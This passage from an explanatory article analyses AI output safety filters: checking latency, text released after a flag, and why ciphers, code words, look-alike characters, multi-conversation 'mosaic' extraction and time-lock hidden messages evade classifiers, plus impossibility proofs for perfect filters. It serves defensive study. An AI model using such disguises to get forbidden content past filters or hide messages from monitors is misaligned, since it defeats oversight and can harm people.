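if the model pauses while the guard checks each sentence, and

$$T_{\text{parallel}} = T_{\text{dec}} + (M-1)\Delta + D, \qquad \Delta = \max\left(0,\; D - \tfrac{N}{M}\,g\right)$$

if the model continues writing during the checks. The quantity $\Delta$ is the time by which a check outlasts the writing of the next sentence. The final $D$ remains because the model has nothing left to write during the last check.

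In Yu and colleagues' tests, an average response had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and each check took 36 ms. Kavumba and colleagues measured 9.8 ms per token for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on an Nvidia H100 chip. These figures come from different set-ups, so combining them gives only an illustration. Writing the response takes 160 × 9.8 = 1,568 ms. One check at the end brings the total to 1,604 ms. Pausing for a check after each of the 16 sentences adds 576 ms instead, for a total of 2,144 ms. With parallel checks, the model takes 98 ms to write a sentence and the guard takes 36 ms to check it, so $\Delta$ is zero and the total is again 1,604 ms.

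The totals don't show how soon the first words appear, which is the difference a user would notice most. The token-by-token row below uses StreamGuard, which takes 9.5 ms per check, and assumes that the system shows each token while the guard is still checking it.

| Schedule | First text visible | All text visible | Seen when a flag comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response checked before display | 1,604 ms | 1,604 ms | Nothing |
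| Each sentence, model pauses | 134 ms | 2,144 ms | Earlier sentences |
| Each sentence, in parallel | 134 ms | 1,604 ms | Earlier sentences |
| Each token, in parallel | 10 ms | 1,568 ms | Everything up to the flagged token |
| Display first, one check at the end | 10 ms | 1,568 ms | The whole response |

Checking each sentence in parallel shows the user the first text after about an eighth of a second and finishes as early as a single check at the end. The advantage grows with larger models. In Kavumba and colleagues' measurements, Llama 3 70B took 99.2 ms per token. At that speed, a user would wait almost 16 seconds if the system held back the full response, but only about one second for the first checked sentence.

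A model that writes more than about 278 tokens per second has to wait for the guard, because it finishes a ten-token sentence in less than 36 ms. At 320 tokens per second, the formula gives 107 ms of added time (Yu and colleagues report 102.5 ms), still far less than the 576 ms with pauses.

SentGuard would be too slow to check each token before display. With one token per piece instead of ten, the parallel formula gives a total of about 5.8 seconds. Guards that check each token can be much faster because they keep their earlier calculations and process only the new token, whereas SentGuard writes out a verdict at every check.

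### Text that gets out after the flag

These calculations assume that the system stops as soon as the guard raises a flag. When Sharma and colleagues paid invited participants to attack their prototype, the software error mentioned earlier sometimes let the system release up to 128 more tokens after a flag. That is around a hundred words, or most of an average response in Yu and colleagues' tests. One participant submitted what looked like a universal jailbreak, the only report that appeared to answer all ten of the test's forbidden questions. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but the error let the text through. The team did not count the report as a success against the classifiers, though a real attacker would still have received the text.

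Text can also get out because the guard is slow. If the system displays tokens while the guard is still deciding, Kavumba and colleagues estimate the number of further tokens that reach the user as

$$L_{\text{extra}} = \max\left(0,\; \lceil \rho \rceil - 1\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{r}{g},$$

where $r$ is the time the guard needs for a decision. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For StreamGuard and Llama 3 8B, $\rho$ is 9.5/9.8, or 0.97, so no further token gets out. A guard that needed 25 ms would let through two. This counts only the delay in reaching a verdict, and a guard that recognises the harm a paragraph late will expose the whole paragraph however fast it runs.

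Microsoft warns developers that if Azure's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered. The response then includes an error message indicating that the content wasn't checked, and the developer's application has to check for this error. An operator could instead refuse to show unchecked text, but then every filter failure would also interrupt the service for harmless users.

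### Withdrawing text from the screen

Azure's Asynchronous Filter is designed so that flags can arrive after the text has been displayed. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the song arrives a token at a time. Azure then sends a message that covers about 1,000 characters already sent, followed by a flag for copyrighted text, and ends the stream. Microsoft strongly recommends that the application then take action, such as redacting the displayed text. Azure can't remove the text because it is already on the customer's system.

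When Microsoft (2023) introduced the option to display text before the filter has checked it, the company acknowledged that users might see harmful content that the default would have blocked, and limited the option to approved customers. By April 2026 any customer could turn it on. Microsoft suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and recommends the buffered default for chatbots in regulated industries. The company also doesn't treat withdrawing a passage as equivalent to blocking it, and warns that text flagged after display may fall outside its Customer Copyright Commitment, under which it defends customers against copyright claims.

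Withdrawal after display is the weakest schedule against a user who wants the content, because the user can copy the text, photograph the screen or record it as it appears. A developer who calls the model directly receives the text as data, so a program can save it before any flag arrives. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their own system has the same limit, since it can't take back an early sentence that passed if a later one causes a flag. But a buffer releases only text that has passed a check, unlike withdrawal after display.

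A visible deletion also gives information away. If an answer appears and then vanishes, the user learns that the model generated it and a separate filter removed it, whereas an ordinary refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. The user can also see roughly which passage came before the removal. Stopping a stream partway also shows roughly where the score crossed the threshold. Holding back the whole response and returning a standard message reveals much less, only that something in the exchange was not allowed.

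Withdrawing text after display works better when the user never wanted the text. A student who gets an insult from a tutoring app has no reason to save it, so removing it quickly does some good, and a second of exposure may be acceptable in exchange for a faster response. But a user who wants dangerous technical instructions can take a screenshot in that second.

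## Why re-encoded text gets past a filter

Checking every sentence before display helps only if the filter can recognise forbidden content. A user who wants such content can ask the model for re-encoded text, which is text written in another form that anyone who knows the encoding rule can convert back to the original.

Suppose a provider forbids soup recipes, and its filter blocks the sentence "Simmer the leeks for twenty minutes." If the model shifts each letter one place forward in the alphabet, the first three words become "Tjnnfs uif mfflt". A classifier trained only on plain English probably won't detect the recipe, but the user can shift the letters back and read it.

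### Three conditions

Let $x$ be the forbidden text, $E$ the rule that disguises it, $D$ the rule that reverses the disguise, $s$ the classifier's score and $\theta$ the threshold for blocking. The disguise works only if three things are true together:

1. The guarded model can write $E(x)$ accurately.
2. The recipient can undo it, so that $D(E(x)) = x$.
3. The classifier misses it, so that $s(E(x)) < \theta$ even though $s(x) \ge \theta$.

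A weak model often fails to write re-encoded text because it makes mistakes in the cipher or loses track of the content while working out the letters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. So an encoding that fails with one model may work with its successor, even if the filter hasn't changed.

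Recipients rarely have much trouble recovering the original text. Software reverses common encodings instantly, and people can read many altered spellings without help. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people read altered Chinese characters. They either split a character into its visible parts, writing "add" as the characters for "strength" and "mouth" side by side, or swapped parts for similar-looking symbols from other scripts. Two annotators saw 572 of these altered forms without context and named the original character 99.13% of the time.

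A classifier can miss disguised harmful text because it can't decode the text, or because it decodes the text but doesn't judge it harmful. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these failures by having 12 language models, acting as moderators, write down the characters they saw, then the message, then a verdict. The first error came in reading the characters in 17% to 34% of cases, in recovering the message in 10% to 15%, and in the verdict in 27% to 39%, depending on how closely the researchers required the transcripts to match. Many of the wrong verdicts probably have nothing to do with the disguise, since the models agreed with the benchmark's labels on only about 65% of unaltered texts. But the reading and recovery errors show that models often fail to decode text that people read easily.

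### Why the classifier misses what the model can write

Guards are usually smaller than the models they check, because they have to process a great deal of text cheaply. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the output-only classifier was smaller than Claude Haiku 3.5, while the guarded model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Having a Haiku-sized classifier read the responses raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%. Because the guarded model is larger, it may be able to use a cipher or a language that its classifier can barely read. It can also work through a cipher step by step before answering, which a classifier that scores each token as it arrives cannot do.

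Some evidence on the effect of a guard's size comes from guards that check the actions of AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a bank account. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, compared the verdicts of 19 guards on 1,220 such actions before and after translating only the user's request from English. Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation changed verdicts more often than a trivial change in spacing did, by 1.5 percentage points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. The share of attacks caught showed a statistically clear fall only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the largest such fall was 7.4 points, in Amharic. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly blocked more harmless actions instead.

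The results for the biggest commercial models shifted by about a point at most, but this is limited evidence that they can handle other languages. Only one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was tested in the two rarest languages, Swahili and Amharic. It gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request, which means it wasn't using the request and the request's language couldn't have affected its verdicts. The researchers also left the action in English, so the experiment probably understates how hard it is for an output filter to judge a response written entirely in Amharic.

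Large models are also vulnerable to altered characters. Wang and colleagues tested 12 models as moderators, including large ones such as GPT-5.5. Across all 12, altering the characters reversed or otherwise spoiled 24.3% of the verdicts that had been correct on the original text. Some wrong verdicts also became right, so overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 percentage points. The share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 points, and the share of other texts that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. Warning the models that characters might have been altered barely helped. With text input, it raised the share of correct verdicts that survived by 1 to 1.5 points.

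### How altered words break into unfamiliar tokens

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, in which many common words have a token of their own. A small change to a word can make the tokeniser cut it up quite differently. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of "doctor" mistyped as "doctro", which breaks into fragments that the model has rarely seen together. Ciphers and encodings break up the whole text in this way. *Broken-Token* (2025) notes that such text splits into many more tokens than ordinary prose, and shorter ones.

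Tao, Friedland and Kong measured the effect with five families of tokenisers in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026). When they corrupted a tenth of the text, each changed character altered between 2.7 and 3.7 tokens, while each deleted word altered between 1.0 and 1.7. So changing one letter of "leeks" can disturb the token sequence more than deleting the word.

They also trained four models in the same way to represent the meaning of sentences. One took individual characters as input, and the others took ordinary tokens. When a tenth of the characters were replaced at random, the character-based model kept 70% of its performance on a test of sentence similarity, and the others kept 49% to 55%. The difference supports tokenisation as a cause, but tokenisation can't be the whole explanation, because a missing word affected the representation about three times as much as a misspelling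 that disturbed the same number of tokens.

None of these were safety classifiers, and the errors were random, whereas an attacker can choose which words to alter. In *SinoGlyphBench*, altering only the words that mattered most to the verdict did more damage than altering only the words around them. *Baszta* (2026) describes a safety classifier for Polish and traces the classifier's remaining failures on a hate-speech test to the same kinds of change: inserted spaces, look-alike letters and numbers in place of letters. The classifier scored only 0.41 on hateful posts with added spaces.

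Tokenisation also disturbs the guarded model's input, so it can't by itself explain why that model can interpret re-encoded text that the classifier misses. The guarded model was probably trained on far more misspelt, encoded and foreign text, and it has more capacity to learn from it. Training can make up some of the difference. When Tao and colleagues trained language models further on corrupted text, a measure of how much character errors changed the models' predictions fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

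### Training on ordinary prose

A classifier learns from its training examples which features are associated with harm. If most of the harmful examples state their purpose openly, the classifier can do well in training by detecting blunt language, and then miss the same content when it is worded more softly.

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found this pattern in four guards. He prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same but varying the wording from indirect to blunt. He set every guard to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions but only 15% of the indirect ones. The other three flagged 76% to 99% of the blunt versions and 40% to 59% of the indirect ones.

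A further experiment suggests that bluntness itself causes the guard to flag requests. Karne measured how Qwen3Guard's internal activations differ between blunt and indirect requests, then added that difference to the activations while the guard read indirect requests that the protected model would answer. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text was unchanged.

The protected model was also weakest on the indirect wording that the guards missed. It answered 12 of the 647 requests in their blunt form and 340 in their indirect form. This suggests that refusals and filters are more likely to fail together than an operator would hope. However, Karne tested prompts, and responses may be harder to phrase indirectly. A useful recipe has to give the ingredients and steps somewhere, even if the request only hinted at the dish.

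### What a reader needs to undo the disguise

Ways of disguising text differ in how much a reader must see to recover the content, and this determines which kind of filter might catch them.

| Needed to undo it | Disguise | Soup example |
|---|---|---|
| The response | Altered spelling or spacing | S 1 m m 3 r   t h 3   l 3 3 k s |
| The response | Look-alike characters | Simmer the lееks (with the Cyrillic letter е in "leeks") |
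| The response | Standard encoding (Base64) | U2ltbWVyIHRoZSBsZWVrcw== |
| The response | Simple cipher | Tjnnfs uif mfflt |
| The response | Another language | Faites mijoter les poireaux |
| The response and the earlier conversation | Agreed code words | Rehearse the violins in the hall for twenty minutes |
| The response and the earlier conversation | Metaphor or riddle | Let the green soldiers rest in their warm bath |
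| Several responses | Content in separate parts | One answer about buying leeks, one about softening vegetables, one about using a blender |

When the response alone is enough to recover the original text, an output-only classifier has all the information it needs. Base64, for example, is a public standard for writing any data in letters, digits and a few symbols, and anyone who recognises it can decode it. If the classifier misses a recipe in Base64, a more capable classifier or better training data might catch it. However, Glukhov and colleagues argue formally that developers can't prepare for every disguise.

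Code words present a different problem. If the user and the model have agreed that "violins" means leeks, "hall" means pot and "rehearse" means simmer, the response in the table is a cooking instruction. An output-only classifier must give it the same score as identical text meant as advice to a conductor, so a classifier of any size must either block both or allow both.

The boundary between the two groups isn't sharp. A reader who hasn't seen the conversation might still guess that green soldiers in a warm bath are vegetables, especially if the response also mentions salt. Longer responses give more clues, and some riddles depend on common knowledge instead of a private agreement.

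When content is spread over several responses, each response may be harmless on its own. Many people who ask how to choose leeks or clean a blender aren't making soup. If all the questions come up in one conversation, an exchange classifier may be able to recognize the recipe from the combined answers. But if the user asks them in separate conversations or from separate accounts, a filter that reads one conversation at a time can classify every response correctly and the user still gets the whole recipe.

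### Reconstruction and output obfuscation

Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers. One, the reconstruction attack, disguises a harmful question by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, spreading them through a longer text and having the model put them back together. In the soup example, the text would look to the input classifier like a long document about something else, with a few stray words about leeks and pots, but the model would reassemble the question about soup and answer it.

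A plain answer would still have to pass the output-only classifier, so where needed, attackers also got the model to disguise its response, which is called output obfuscation. The term covers disguises that a reader can undo from the response alone, such as Base64, as well as code words and riddles. In one case Anthropic describes, attackers had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings".

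In a reconstruction attack, the prompt contains a question split into pieces, which the model assembles and may answer in a single response. Spreading content over several responses splits the answer instead, and the user assembles it.

In the earlier system, the input classifier received the encoding rule, but the encoded text went to a separate output classifier that didn't have the rule. Attackers still had to give the model the rule, usually in the prompt, where a classifier can detect it. This especially limits private codes, because attackers have to explain them instead of just naming them as they would a common encoding, and a long explanation is easier to notice.

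### What the disguise costs the attacker

A model that has to maintain a cipher while solving a chemistry problem does worse at the chemistry. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and proposed a way to measure it. Judging whether a dangerous answer is correct takes expertise, so they used questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They made models refuse these harmless questions, used jailbreaks to get around the refusals, and compared the answers with those of the original model. If $A_0$ is the original accuracy and $A_J$ the accuracy among the answers the jailbreak obtains, the jailbreak tax is

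$$\text{JTax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}.$$

Eight types of jailbreak reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92% of the original accuracy on mathematics. Some were about equally good at getting an answer, so getting past a safeguard doesn't show how useful the answer is.

Cunningham and colleagues made a similar measurement for disguised text. They gave Claude Opus 4 the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and let it reason before choosing an answer. They repeated the test with two attacks, each of which split the request into pieces and disguised the response. The last two columns below are calculated from their results, and the final one adjusts for the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

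| Condition | Accuracy | Share of accuracy lost | Share of the score above guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 74.2% | – | 100% |
| First attack | 32.3% | 56% | 15% |
| Second attack | 49% | 34% | 49% |

Under the first attack, the model did only slightly better than guessing and was wrong about two times in three. Its average accuracy under the two attacks was about 41%, which might suggest that disguise alone protects against misuse.

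An attacker who knows both attacks will use the one that reduces accuracy less, so a defender should look at the smallest loss among the disguises that get through, rather than the average. The second attack kept 17 points more accuracy than the first, even though it also disguised the response. Nothing in the results suggests that 49% is the most that any disguise can preserve, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find others that preserve more. Neither attack used code words or any other disguise that depends on the input, so the results don't show how much those would reduce accuracy.

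The gap also matters more for a long task than for a single question. As a rough illustration, suppose a task requires five correct answers in a row, each with the same independent chance of being right as a GPQA answer. The chance of getting all five right is 22% without a disguise, 2.8% under the second attack and 0.35% under the first. The two attacks differ by 17 points on one question, but the second is eight times as likely as the first to succeed at the whole task.

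More capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Nineteen used ciphers to disguise both the question and the answer. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with the maximum time to think, lost 7.7%. These averages include jailbreaks without ciphers, which reduced the stronger models' accuracy very little. The loss from complex ciphers shrank more slowly as the models improved.

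The loss of accuracy also depends on the type of task. Averaged over all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning of the five sets, and by 12.0% on a set of biology questions that mostly test recall. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 carried out a task as an agent, a smaller group of jailbreaks lowered its performance by 40% on average. So disguise may still hinder long, complicated work even when it hardly affects the recall of facts.

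Zhu and colleagues also tested the jailbreaks against Anthropic's newest classifier, using 25 harmful biology prompts. The classifier caught most of the jailbreaks nearly every time. Some complex ciphers got through in more than half of the attempts, but they still reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The strongest attack in the study, which didn't rely on a cipher, got through more often and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a frontier model much less capable when they argue that it is safe to release.

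## What can be proved about the limits of output filters

Training a classifier on more disguises or giving it more computing power may help it catch text that used to get through. Whether such changes could ever produce a filter that makes no mistakes is a mathematical question. Glukhov and colleagues gave three arguments in 2023 that in general they can't, and Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues revised those arguments in *Position* (2024) for a machine-learning conference. Later work has clarified which policies such arguments cover and what they assume.

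### Judging what a program will do

The first argument concerns programs. Suppose a policy forbids programs that delete files, and a model writes a program that checks the odd numbers in turn and wipes the disk if it finds one equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. The even number 6 has this property, since 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, but mathematicians have never found an odd number that has it or proved that none exists. To be sure of judging this program correctly, a filter would have to settle that question.

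No filter can tell, for every program, whether running it would delete a file. This follows from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. Given any program M, a programmer could write a second program that simulates M without touching any files and then, if M stops, deletes one. The second program deletes a file if and only if M stops, so a filter that could always predict deletion would solve the halting problem.

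Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that the set $P$ of permitted strings is undecidable, so no algorithm can correctly determine for every string whether it is permitted. Rice's theorem concerns the results a program returns, but a program can do damage without returning any. Amer, Kinczel and Long therefore proved a version for the actions a program performs, such as deleting a file, in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026).

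The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too. The operator can also avoid the difficulty by permitting only programs whose maximum number of steps the filter can calculate from the code. The filter can then run each program and check what it does.

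$P$ is undecidable only because of the programs it contains. It would still be undecidable if a filter could judge every recipe, letter and essay perfectly. So Glukhov and colleagues are right that no algorithm can judge all text under such a policy, but their result gives no reason to think that a recipe is hard to judge.

### Any permitted text could be a disguise

The second argument covers text of any kind and of limited length, so it is closer to how chatbots are used. Let $g$ be a reversible transformation of strings, meaning that it never turns two different strings into the same one. The argument relies on the earlier principle that if $x$ is forbidden, then $g(x)$ is forbidden too, provided the recipient knows the reverse transformation $g^{-1}$. It also assumes that a model can follow instructions to write $g(x)$ instead of $x$. If the user might know any such $g^{-1}$, and the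 filter doesn't know which, then the provider must either permit every string or forbid every string.

A model with only four possible responses shows why. The provider forbids "Simmer the leeks" and permits the other three.

| Response the filter sees | Swap the user may have agreed with the model | What the user then understands |
|---|---|---|
| Boil the eggs | "Boil the eggs" and "Simmer the leeks" change places | Simmer the leeks |
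| Toast the bread | "Toast the bread" and "Simmer the leeks" change places | Simmer the leeks |
| Slice the melon | "Slice the melon" and "Simmer the leeks" change places | Simmer the leeks |
| Simmer the leeks | None | Simmer the leeks |

A user who wants boiled eggs and a user who has agreed on the first swap both receive the words "Boil the eggs". A filter that reads only those words can't tell the two users apart, so it has to block the words for both if it must never let the leek recipe through. The same reasoning applies to the bread and the melon, so the filter ends up blocking everything, and the only other consistent policy is to forbid nothing.

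The general proof works the same way. Suppose there are a permitted string $w$ and a forbidden string $y$, and let $g$ swap them. Then $w = g(y)$, so $w$ may be a disguised version of $y$. Since the user may know how to reverse $g$, the principle makes $w$ forbidden, which contradicts the assumption that $w$ is permitted.

The proof's weak point is the word "may". Under the principle, $g(y)$ is forbidden if the user knows the reverse transformation, but the proof shows only that the user might know it. "Toast the bread" still means toast to someone who has agreed on the egg swap, and no single swap makes all four responses forbidden. The proof therefore shows that a filter that sees only the response must block every response if it is never to miss a disguised one. An operator who accepts some misses can block only "Simmer the leeks". The number of misses then depends on how often users agree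 on such swaps, which the proof does not address.

The swaps in the table are also less useful to an attacker than they look. To set up the egg swap, the user must already have the words "Simmer the leeks", so the user learns only which of four known strings the model chose. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that real attackers seldom know the permitted outputs in advance and would use a general rule, such as a cipher. But a cipher usually produces gibberish such as "Tjnnfs uif mfflt", which a filter that accepts only the three permitted responses would block. A real chatbot's filter can't be that strict, because programmers have good reasons to ask for encoded data. Agreed code words are closer to the case the theorem describes because they produce ordinary sentences.

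The assumption about the model's abilities has become more realistic. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues noted that models often made mistakes in arithmetic, and expected tools for running code to make up for this. Their 2024 version includes a conversation in which GPT-4-turbo wrote unsafe replies in encrypted form and other models failed to recognise them as harmful. More recent cipher tests on Claude models suggest that the assumption now holds for many disguises, though the models lose some accuracy.

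### If the filter can read the conversation

An exchange classifier can search the conversation for the transformation the user gave the model. In the four-string example, a filter that has read the agreement about eggs and leeks can block "Boil the eggs" and still let the toast recipe through. Glukhov and colleagues stated in 2023 that their strict result about outputs would not apply to a filter that considers both the input and the output.

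They argue that such a filter would still face the first problem. A user can describe the transformation as a program, and determining what an arbitrary program does is undecidable.

However, the filter doesn't have to predict the outcome, because the operator has already run the model. The user gets a disguised response only if the model finishes carrying out the instructions, and a filter with the same computing power and tools could repeat those steps. Undecidability arises from programs that may run forever, but an attacker gains nothing from a program that never produces an answer. The practical difficulty is again that the classifier is usually less capable than the model it checks.

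A filter can't always decode a response, even with the encoding rule. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a separate private key can decrypt it. A filter with only the published key and the encrypted response couldn't read the response. It could still detect the user's request for encryption, which is unusual in most conversations. If the model used a separate tool to encrypt the text, the operator could also check the text before it reached the tool.

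### Assembling forbidden content from permitted answers

Even a filter that reads whole conversations can miss content that a user collects in several of them. Glukhov and colleagues call this approach Mosaic Prompts. A forbidden text $w$ consists of pieces $e_1, \dots, e_n$ and a structure $S$ that says how to combine them:

$$w = S(e_1, \dots, e_n).$$

Each piece can be permitted on its own. For example, a malicious program can be made of ordinary functions that each have legitimate uses.

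Glukhov and colleagues then consider the extreme case of a filter that allows only two responses, such as "yes" and "no". Computers store each character of English text as eight binary digits, or bits. In each conversation, the user asks the model to compose the forbidden text privately and report one bit of it, with "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0. The letter S is 01010011, so eight conversations would return no, yes, no, yes, no, no, yes, yes. "Simmer the leeks for twenty minutes." has 36 characters, including spaces and the full stop, so it takes 288 conversations. A standard refusal counts as one of the two responses, so any chatbot that sometimes gives another answer has the two responses this method needs. Only a filter that always returns the same response can prevent this.

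A strict list of approved responses therefore slows the attack but doesn't stop it. With 1,024 approved responses, each response can carry ten bits, so sending the sentence takes 29 conversations.

The extreme case has practical obstacles. A model's choice of words is partly random, so the user would have to get the model to compose exactly the same sentence 288 times. The result also depends on the assumption that no input filter blocks the instructions, and an operator who looks across conversations might notice hundreds of requests for single bits.

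Larger pieces avoid most of these obstacles, but the user must know which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together. Glukhov and colleagues point out that single letters are useless as pieces, because anyone who knows how to arrange them already has the text. The remaining danger depends on the subject. In programming, a skilled user may need only a few functions, while a novice may not know what to request. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, using measures such as monitoring users and limiting what untrusted users and inputs can reach.

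### Policies that allow an exact filter

Amer and colleagues, in a preprint dated November 2026, state precisely when a perfect filter exists. Their filter, called a guard, receives a prompt $u$ and a response $w$, and must always reach a verdict. A policy is a fixed set $B$ of forbidden strings. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden response, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Exactness is the difficult property, because a guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything.

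The theorem assumes that the model can produce every finite string, given the right prompt and the right random choices. An exact guard then exists if and only if $B$ is decidable. One direction is immediate, because if an algorithm can decide whether a string belongs to $B$, the guard can simply run it. The other direction turns an exact guard into such an algorithm:

1. Take any string $w$. Try combinations of prompts and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces $w$. The search must end, because the model can produce every string.
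2. Give the guard $w$ together with the prompt that produced it.
3. An exact guard blocks $w$ if $w$ belongs to $B$ and passes it otherwise, so its verdict decides the question.

If $B$ is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many errors. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide $B$, which is impossible. A sound guard never lets a forbidden string through, so it must block infinitely many permitted strings.

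Because this guard reads the prompt, the theorem also covers filters that the strict result of Glukhov and colleagues leaves out. Whether an exact guard exists depends on the policy:

| What the policy forbids | Exact guard |
|---|---|
| Text that contains a phrase from a fixed list | Exists |
| False statements of arithmetic | Impossible |
| Programs that would ever perform a listed harmful action | Impossible |
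| Messages that would lead a perfect follower of instructions to a harmful action | Impossible |

The follower in the last row has unlimited time and memory and carries out any program exactly. Amer and colleagues stress that a person isn't such a follower and that they have not proved a theorem about persuasion.

Some disguises are decidable. Suppose a policy's forbidden set $B$ contains a list of phrases and every string that turns into one of them under Base64 decoding or a letter shift. A program can try each decoding and search the result for the phrases, so an exact guard exists. This doesn't contradict Glukhov and colleagues, because their forbidden set depends on what the recipient can decode, while $B$ is the same for every recipient. $B$ therefore can't express a ban on a sentence about violins that applies only if the user and the model have agreed that "violins" means "leeks".

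Real models stop at a maximum length, so the set of possible responses is finite. An exact guard therefore always exists in principle, because a table could list the correct verdict for each response. In practice the table would be too large to build, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{800}$ responses of 160 tokens. If the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce a correct guard for every maximum length.

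If a policy forbids infinitely many strings, no algorithm can correctly determine from the code, for every possible guard, whether the guard is sound. This holds even for the ban on "purple", which a simple search for the word enforces exactly. An inspector may well still be able to prove that a particular guard is sound.

### Checking actions instead of text

Amer and colleagues contrast guards with monitors, which check each action of a running program and can stop the program before the action takes place. An exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether a sequence of actions breaks the policy. This is easy if the policy is a list of forbidden actions, because the monitor only has to compare the next action with the list.

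A guard that reads the code of the program that searches for an odd number has to predict whether the program will ever wipe the disk. A monitor can let the search run for years and intervene only if the program tries to delete something. If the monitor observes every action and can stop each one in time, it blocks every forbidden deletion and never interrupts a harmless program. Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling what an AI agent does over judging the text in which it requests an action.

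A chatbot's action is usually to deliver text to a person. The monitor then has to decide whether the text is forbidden before the person sees it, which is the same problem the guard faces. A monitor could exactly enforce a ban on sending email outside a company, but to enforce a ban on emails with harmful advice, it would still have to judge the advice. Monitoring therefore helps little against disguised text that a user wants to read, unless the harm depends on a later action that another monitor can stop.

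### Filters with limited computing time

Even if an exact filter exists, it may take too long to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, study this problem with a tool from cryptography called a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. In the best-known kind, the solver starts from a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$:

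$$s = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are prime numbers that the maker keeps secret.

With $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, a solver who knows only that $n = 77$ squares ten times in a row and gets 16. The maker can reduce the exponent $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ to its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1) = 60$, which is 4, and then calculate $2^4 = 16$. With large primes and billions of squarings, the maker still finishes quickly. Cryptographers believe that the solver has no shortcut, even with many computers working in parallel, but nobody has proved this, so the theorems depend on this assumption.

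The main theorem concerns input filters. Writing a prompt involves many arbitrary choices, such as whether to begin with "Can you" or "Could you". An attacker's program can encrypt a harmful request, lock the key in a time-lock puzzle, and use the resulting digits to make these choices. A filter that can't solve the puzzle can't tell the digits from random ones, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one. A model with more time can recover the digits from the wording, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that behaves this way and an attacker whose prompts can't be detected by any filter that runs much faster than the model.

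That model is artificial, and in their preprint *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that its behaviour may be contrived. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) add that the theorem doesn't show that any given deployed model can be jailbroken, because the proof builds a new model around an ordinary one. Ball and colleagues argue that an outside party who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever is inside, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against certifying a filter for every possible model, but a much weaker reason to expect a filter to fail on a particular chatbot whose developer trained it and can examine it.

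Their theorem about output filters is stronger in one way, since it covers filters that read both the prompt and the response and take longer to run than the model. For every model, they construct a second one whose responses count as harmful but that no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's. The second model hides a message in its choice of words, behind a puzzle that would take any efficient filter too long to solve. The theorem's measure of harm can take far longer to compute than the filter takes to run, so it can depend on the hidden message.

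But a user without the secret primes can't solve the puzzle either, so this disguise doesn't help someone seeking forbidden content. Ball and colleagues are concerned with a different kind of harm, where the consequences of a response are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem supports the claim that no efficient filter can predict every harmful consequence, but it is poor evidence about ciphers and code words that a user can read.

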